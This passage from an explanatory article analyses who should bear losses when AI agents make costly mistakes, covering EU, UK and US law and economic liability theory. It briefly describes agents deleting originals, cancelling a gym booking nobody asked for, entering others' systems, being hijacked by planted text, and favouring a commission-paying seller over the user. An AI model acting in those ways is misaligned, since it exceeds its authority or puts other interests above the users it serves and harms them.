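Coyle confirms that the directive does not cover money lost solely through a payment error. A European user therefore has to rely on contract law or other national rules to recover the ticket price, even if the agent was clearly defective.

Suppose another user asks an agent to remove duplicates from a photo library, and it deletes 4,000 originals. The user can plausibly call this an obvious malfunction and ask for the logs. The developer might answer that the instruction was ambiguous or that the user ignored a warning. The court can reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault. The directive generally allows the defence that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this would be hard to argue here because agents are already known to delete the wrong files.

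The user may still receive less than the photographs are worth to the family. Compensation would cover a €900 bill from a data recovery firm, for example, but the family can also claim for the distress of losing the photographs only if national law allows it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. It left national law to decide which kinds of loss people could recover, so it might have helped with some purely financial claims that the product rules exclude. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

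The UK has not followed the EU. Its strict liability rules date from 1987 and, as Coyle notes, remain largely confined to physical goods. The Consumer Rights Act gives UK consumers a narrower remedy for the photographs. If digital content from a company damages a consumer's other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the company must repair it or pay compensation. A developer could argue that its agent is a service and not digital content, but it would still be liable if it had not used reasonable care and skill.

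### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

A few US lawmakers have tried to address responsibility for AI directly. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company or person that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would rule out an argument like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new right to compensation. A user who sues over the $640 ticket still has to prove negligence or another basis for liability, and the economic loss rule still applies. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. The word "used" also covers people who delegate tasks. If the gym case had happened in California, Andrew couldn't have used the defence that the agent acted on its own, but he could have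 argued that he neither asked for nor foresaw the cancellation.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. Congress has not passed it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Axios describes a law against non-consensual intimate images as the main federal AI-specific statute enacted so far.

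### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks regulators should rely on existing law first. In April 2026, he told lawmakers that the agency would use its current powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud but shouldn't become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). At a Reuters event in September, he objected to companies describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way to avoid responsibility. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied.

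Ferguson's comparison works well when an agent carries out a harmful instruction, but in the $640 example the agent did something other than what the user asked. In that situation it is more useful to ask whether the developer designed and described the tool properly. Ferguson's record suggests he would focus on the description. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product illegally. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do, as Brinsa recounts. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

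According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to dealing with what AI agents do. The federal anti-hacking law requires intentional access, but a company whose agent enters someone else's system may not have intended it to.

### Lawsuits so far

Most lawsuits pending against AI companies concern harms other than users' losses from mistakes like a wrong purchase or deleted files. Axios counts a dozen against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance allegedly linked to ChatGPT. Frankfurt Kurnit mentions a suit in which Florida's attorney general calls ChatGPT addictive and unreliable. Patients have also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied them care.

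Such a claim may take a long time to produce a useful ruling. Few lawyers would sue a developer over $640, let alone over the $120 or $240 that a cap might leave. If the user goes to small claims court or arbitration, the decision will probably bind nobody else, and a developer that expects to lose can avoid a decision by refunding the fare. A business whose database was destroyed has more reason to sue, but its contract with the developer may also limit liability. The first important ruling could therefore come in a case brought by someone with a serious injury or by a stranger who never accepted any terms.

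## How the cost should be divided

Lawmakers could change the rules on agents' mistakes before courts settle what the current ones mean. Economists judge a liability rule mainly by its effect on the total cost of accidents, which includes the losses, the precautions against them and the expense of resolving disputes. Moving a $400 loss from a user to a developer doesn't reduce that total unless it changes how one of them behaves.

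### Who could have prevented the loss

Judge Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, comes from a case in which both sides could have prevented part of the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor after men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and sank with a cargo of flour. Pumps on nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand let the barge's owner recover all of the collision damages but only two thirds of the damages from the sinking.

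A court could divide the cost of the $640 flight similarly. The developer would be responsible for the wrong booking, but a user who read "non-refundable" in the confirmation email and let the free cancellation period pass would share the loss.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted courts to place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider". A court that applies Hand's formula has to work out whether a precaution was worth taking. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish edition of a Yale Law Journal article, proposes a simpler test, in which the court decides which side was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That side pays, whether or not it was careless. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi expected this test to make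 cases cheaper to decide. Manufacturers could also spread the losses among their customers through prices.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how carefully people act from how much they do. A negligence rule can make motorists drive carefully, but a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen and so has no financial reason to drive less. Strict liability gives the driver that reason, but if pedestrians can also affect the number of accidents, full compensation removes their reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and losses can give two strangers the right incentives for both care and activity, since each would have to bear the whole loss. For AI agents, activity includes how many errands a user delegates and how many accounts they connect.

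### A $400 loss

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of costing its user $400, an average loss of $8. The developer can halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $1 per user, such as making the agent open the refund conditions before it pays. Users could get the same protection by checking purchases themselves, but that would take $6 worth of effort.

| Who takes the precaution | Precaution | Average loss | Total |
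|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $8 | $8 |
| The developer | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| The user | $6 | $4 | $10 |
| Both, if each halves the risk | $7 | $2 | $9 |

Under Hand's formula, the developer is negligent if it omits the safeguard, which costs $1 and saves $4. The user is not negligent for skipping a $6 check. The developer is also the cheapest cost avoider. The liability rules differ mainly in who bears the $4 of losses that remain after the safeguard. Users bear them under negligence, while under strict liability the developer pays them and raises its price.

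If users know how risky each agent is, competition produces the $5 result even when developers owe nothing. Users will pay $1 more for an agent that saves them $4, so a developer that omits the safeguard loses customers. But knowing the average risk isn't enough. In Shavell's example, diners know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean, so a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. A developer with an unusually safe agent could face the same problem.

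### Why overselling matters

Suppose advertising has led users to believe the risk is 0.2%. They expect to lose 80 cents a year and think the safeguard would save them 40 cents, so they won't pay $1 for it. If users bear the losses, a developer that adds the safeguard anyway has to charge more than its rivals for something its customers don't value. The likely result is an average loss of $8, when the safeguard and the remaining losses would together have cost $5.

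Negligence liability would lead the provider to install the safeguard, but it would not correct users' underestimate of their losses. Suppose the agent costs $20 a year to supply, plus $1 for the safeguard. Someone who values the service at $23 sees a price of $21 and expects to lose 40 cents, so they subscribe. But the losses that remain even with the safeguard average $4 a year, so the true cost is $25 and the subscriber is $2 worse off on average. Under strict liability, the price would be $25 even before legal costs, and this person would sensibly decline.

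Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, call this effect price-signalling and cite the economist Michael Spence's 1977 paper on what happens when buyers misjudge how often a product fails. Spence considered strict liability, fines and guarantees as remedies. The gap between promised and actual reliability should affect who pays, because a developer can profit from users' misplaced confidence if users bear the losses. If the developer has to cover the actual losses, persuading users that the risk is small doesn't reduce what it pays.

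Strict liability also helps if users are too pessimistic. News stories about deleted databases might lead them to expect a 5% risk and avoid a useful agent, and a reliable promise of compensation could persuade them to use it. However, Shavell notes that the argument applies only to losses that money can compensate. Someone who underestimates the chance of losing irreplaceable family photographs will still take too much risk.

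The evidence that users underestimate agents' risks is indirect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who missed a hidden defect were confident in their work, but their confidence in one piece of code doesn't show how they would estimate yearly losses. The choice of liability rule also depends on competition. According to *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, strict liability works best when sellers compete. A seller with enough market power already charges too much and sells too little, so a negligence rule may be better. Three companies supply the models behind most prominent agents, but they can still compete on price.

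### Careless users

Full compensation could make users careless. Suppose they can halve the remaining risk with a precaution that takes effort worth 20 cents a year, such as writing "refundable only" in their requests. The precaution would save $2, but a user who gets every loss back has no financial reason to take it.

Making users bear a quarter of each loss might not be enough to persuade them to take the precaution. It would save them 50 cents, but users who believe the risk is a tenth of its true size would expect to save only 5 cents. A defence of contributory negligence, under which careless users recover nothing, gives these users a stronger reason to take the precaution, because they would expect to lose 40 cents if they skipped it and nothing if they took it. Of the rules Shavell compared, only strict liability with this defence is efficient when customers misjudge a risk, at least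 for services and for goods that people use up.

The defence can also waste money. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim's carelessness defeats the claim, the injurer may leave the precaution to the victim, which wastes $45. They conclude that the defence should apply only when the victim could prevent the accident more cheaply. By this standard, a developer could use the defence against a user who never mentioned needing a refundable fare, but not against one who missed a detail in the fiftieth approval prompt.

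Subscriptions create a further difficulty, because a user who pays a flat monthly fee has no reason to limit the number of risky bookings. Similarly, Shavell points out that a power mower owner who will be compensated for any accident has no reason to mow less often. He found that no liability rule is fully efficient when customers misjudge the risk of such a durable product. A small fee per purchase would help, because people who delegate more would then contribute more towards the losses.

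### The case for leaving losses with users

The banks and Robinhood already put this position into their terms, and users control the task, the accounts and usually the spending limit. Someone who uses an agent only for calendar entries might reasonably object to paying a higher subscription fee to cover flights booked wrongly for other people.

Polinsky and Shavell make the most developed economic case for this view, although they wrote about products such as cars and drugs. They argue that market forces and regulation already push the makers of widely sold products towards safety, so liability adds little. For example, lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87, but the vaccine did not become safer. Studies of cars and private aircraft also found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability.

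Their other main objection is the cost of litigation. On average, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that a victim receives. In the example, users would receive an average of $4 a year under strict liability. Adding $4 of legal expenses would raise the total from $5 to $9, more than the $8 that users lose with no safeguard and no liability.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that the evidence is scant and that Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. They also argue from principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. This moral argument is weaker when the loss is an airfare rather than a hand, but the doubts about markets apply strongly to agents, because people may not notice that an agent bought a slightly worse fare as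 they would notice a car catching fire. No one has to certify that an agent reads refund conditions, whereas aviation regulators certify aircraft designs. Polinsky and Shavell also stress that insurance already compensates many accident victims, but few people have insurance against a wrong purchase.

Even if users should bear their own losses, it doesn't follow that strangers should bear theirs. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms people who aren't its customers, because those people can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. The two groups may be hard to separate. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) gives the example of a smoker whose family breathes the smoke. Similarly, the car rental firms in the PocketOS case were customers of a company that used an agent, but not of the agent's developer.

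### The case for strict liability

A court can check whether an agent opened the fare conditions, but it can't easily judge whether the developer should have spent another $50 million on making its models more reliable. Shavell made this point in 1980 about companies' research into safer technology, which courts tend to leave out when deciding whether a company took enough care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability encourages all kinds of care, including those a court can't check. Shavell also criticises courts for usually reserving strict liability for uncommon activities, a restriction that would make it less likely to cover agents as more people used them.

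Several people favour moving in this direction, though not always to help users with wrong tickets. The law professor Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for some advanced AI, mainly because of catastrophic risks. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want to apply product liability to AI systems. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. That fits Calabresi's test but doesn't necessarily mean liability without fault. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* supports strict liability where outsiders bear the risk. It argues that Hand's formula permits too much risky activity, because companies that take reasonable precautions don't pay for the remaining harm.

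One objection is that liability could discourage useful new products. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that courts may be biased against unfamiliar risks even when a new product is safer overall. A developer might remove features to avoid liability. Anthropic already bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, and under strict liability other developers could decide not to let their agents book flights.

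A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a mistake. If a user asks for "a nice hotel" and dislikes the one the agent picks, it is hard to argue that the developer owes a refund. Strict liability for agents' purchases would therefore work best when the purchase contradicts a recorded instruction or a specific promise by the developer. The $640 ticket qualifies because the user had asked for a refundable fare.

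### The case for negligence

Ryan Calo, who expects US courts to use negligence for AI, told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that AI systems lack intentions, so the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards such as reasonable care. Judges would also be familiar with negligence. *Why Negligence Dominates Tort* (Henderson, 2002) argued that it would continue to dominate US injury law despite scholars' enthusiasm for strict liability.

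Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes care does not have to pay for the remaining losses. This added incentive to take care matters when few victims claim. Suppose a share s of users who lose $400 successfully claim it from the developer. Without the safeguard, the developer expects to pay $8s per user under either negligence or strict liability. With it, the developer expects to pay $1 per user under negligence and $1 + $4s under strict liability. It therefore has a financial reason to install the safeguard if more than 12.5% of victims successfully claim under negligence, or more than 25% under strict liability.

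These thresholds would favour negligence if victims were equally likely to claim under both rules, but fewer would probably claim under negligence because it is harder to prove. If 5% of victims claimed successfully, a negligent developer would expect to pay 40 cents per user and would save money by leaving out the $1 safeguard. Strict liability would encourage more care if its simpler claims raised that share to, say, 40%. Negligence seems more promising for large business losses, where the victim can afford lawyers and experts.

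### Making deployers pay first

Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* calls for developers, banks and merchants to share responsibility. Sharing it could leave a customer chasing several companies that blame one another. The customer would avoid this problem if the deployer had to pay first and then recover the money from its supplier. The deployer chose the supplier, decided what the agent could do and has the agent's records, so it is better placed than the customer to argue about fault.

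Lior supports part of this approach, telling Axios that companies that host or deploy models may deserve some of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm. The approach also gives deployers a reason to test agents before using them and to demand better terms from suppliers.

Small deployers may not be able to get better terms. Suppose a travel agency's booking agent makes 1,000 bookings a year and chooses the wrong $640 fare in ten of them. The agency owes customers $6,400. If its contract caps the supplier's liability at $1,200, the agency bears the other $5,200, even if the fault was entirely in the model. Lawmakers might therefore need to restrict such caps when a deployer passes on claims its customers have won.

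Some companies will also be unable to pay. A start-up whose faulty update costs 100,000 people $400 each owes $40 million. If it has $2 million, its customers can recover at most 5% of their losses, and its owners have little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what the company could pay. Air AI's inability to pay left its customers in a similar position. Compulsory insurance would help, as would a rule that lets customers claim from the larger developer when the deployer has failed. Neither rule about who pays first helps the user of a personal agent that has no deployer.

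### A duty of loyalty

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, one for $100 and the other for $115, and the more expensive shop pays the agent's developer a $6 commission. If the agent buys from that shop, it has bought what the user asked for without malfunctioning, and the user may never discover the $15 loss. A duty of loyalty would require the developer to put the user's interests ahead of its commission. It could also make the developer hand over what it earned by breaking that duty.

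The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), draws on the law governing human representatives and identifies loyalty as one of the main problems with AI agents. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, takes a similar position in its principles for AI financial products. It calls for designs that favour the user over the company's commercial interests, and for default rankings that reflect what the user has said they want.

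In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal of this kind for online platforms. They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users when its business model and duties to shareholders conflict with their interests. Their objection is stronger for an agent that earns commissions than for one that earns only subscription fees. It might justify a ban on undisclosed commissions, which a regulator could enforce more easily than a general duty of loyalty.

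A duty of loyalty would do little to help in the case of the $640 ticket, because an agent that misreads refund conditions isn't favouring anyone. The user would still need a rule about who pays for mistakes.

### Shared reimbursement and guarantees

The UK already makes companies share some losses without a lawsuit. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending a UK bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, and they can deduct up to £100 from the victim's reimbursement. They can refuse to reimburse victims who were grossly negligent, unless those victims were vulnerable.

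This scheme could suit cases in which criminals hijack an agent with planted text. Coyle warns that the present rules fit such cases badly, because they are designed for scams in which a person is deceived into authorising the payment. A revised scheme could cover deceived agents and require the developer to share the cost with the two banks. The developer can make the agent harder to fool, the sending bank can stop suspicious payments, and the receiving bank can close the criminal's account. But the scheme is unsuitable for an agent's honest mistakes, such as buying the wrong fare from a real airline, because neither bank is in a good position to prevent the loss.

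For small purchases that contradict an instruction, a refund guarantee from the developer would probably work better. It could cover up to $1,000 per purchase and require users to report problems promptly. In the $400 example, one user in a hundred would file a claim each year with the safeguard in place. If each claim cost $20 to handle, that would add 20 cents per user and bring the total to $5.20, compared with $9 with litigation. Disputed or fraudulent claims would raise the guarantee's total.

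Amex Agent Purchase Protection suggests that companies may sometimes offer such protection voluntarily. Shavell also notes that customers who realise they can't judge a risk might insist on a guarantee. But users who believe the remaining risk is only 0.1% would value the guarantee at 40 cents, while refunds would cost the developer $4. Competition is therefore least likely to produce guarantees when users most underestimate the risk. Regulators could require guarantees for agents that spend money, with a limit high enough to cover most everyday purchases.

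### Logs and Consumer Reports' principles

To decide whether a guarantee applies, someone has to know what the user asked for and what the agent did. Consumer Reports' principles call for a log, available to the user in near real time, that records what triggered each action, the amount involved and the outcome. For the $640 ticket, a useful log would also need the original instruction and a copy of the fare page. Such a log would contain sensitive information, so the developer would have to protect it and keep it only for a limited time.

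The principles would also restrict what an agent can do. Users would have to set the scope and duration of its authority, and open-ended permissions would expire unless users renewed them. Human review would be available for actions that exceed a set value or are hard to undo. Consumer Reports allows this review either before or immediately after the action, but for a non-refundable purchase, review afterward could be too late.

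Consumer Reports wants a dedicated complaints channel with fixed deadlines, a way to contest or reverse an agent's actions, and repayment of money lost through AI errors, and it opposes mandatory arbitration. A rule requiring repayment of all such losses would come close to strict liability, though its principles don't define an error or specify how a developer and a bank should split the cost. The principles are most useful in everyday disputes where the user has a contract with the company, and they offer little to someone without one, such as the person removed from the gym waitlist.

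### Escrow and insurance

Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have proposed the Agentic Risk Standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes its three layers of protection. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until someone verifies the work. The service provider puts up collateral before its agent can access the user's money. For riskier tasks, an underwriter can charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

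Escrow suits jobs such as making slides, where the user can inspect the result before releasing the fee. It wouldn't protect the $640, because the airline requires payment before it issues the ticket. Covering that loss would require collateral or an underwriter, and the researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk accurately will be the main difficulty. An underwriter could use a developer's records of successful and failed bookings, but those may be a poor guide after the developer changes the model.

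Insurance makes more sense for rare, large losses than for small ones such as a wrong airfare. A small firm with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $50 a year, and might pay $80 to avoid the risk of ruin. If a policy covered $640 losses, much of the premiums would go to administration, and many users could absorb the loss themselves.

A business's ordinary insurance may not cover its agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. Even without such a clause, a general liability policy probably wouldn't pay if a bakery's agent ordered the wrong flour, because these policies mainly cover injury and property damage.

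A few companies sell more specific cover, mostly to businesses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy could help a deployer whose agent becomes less accurate after an update. It might not help if the agent had always chosen the wrong fare in 1% of bookings, because the insurer would have expected that error rate.

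Insurers also face the risk that many customers will make the same claim at once. If 10,000 firms use agents built on one model, a faulty update could harm all of them in the same week. An insurer can limit this exposure by capping its total payout or excluding failures of a shared model, but its customers could then be without cover for the event they most needed to insure against.
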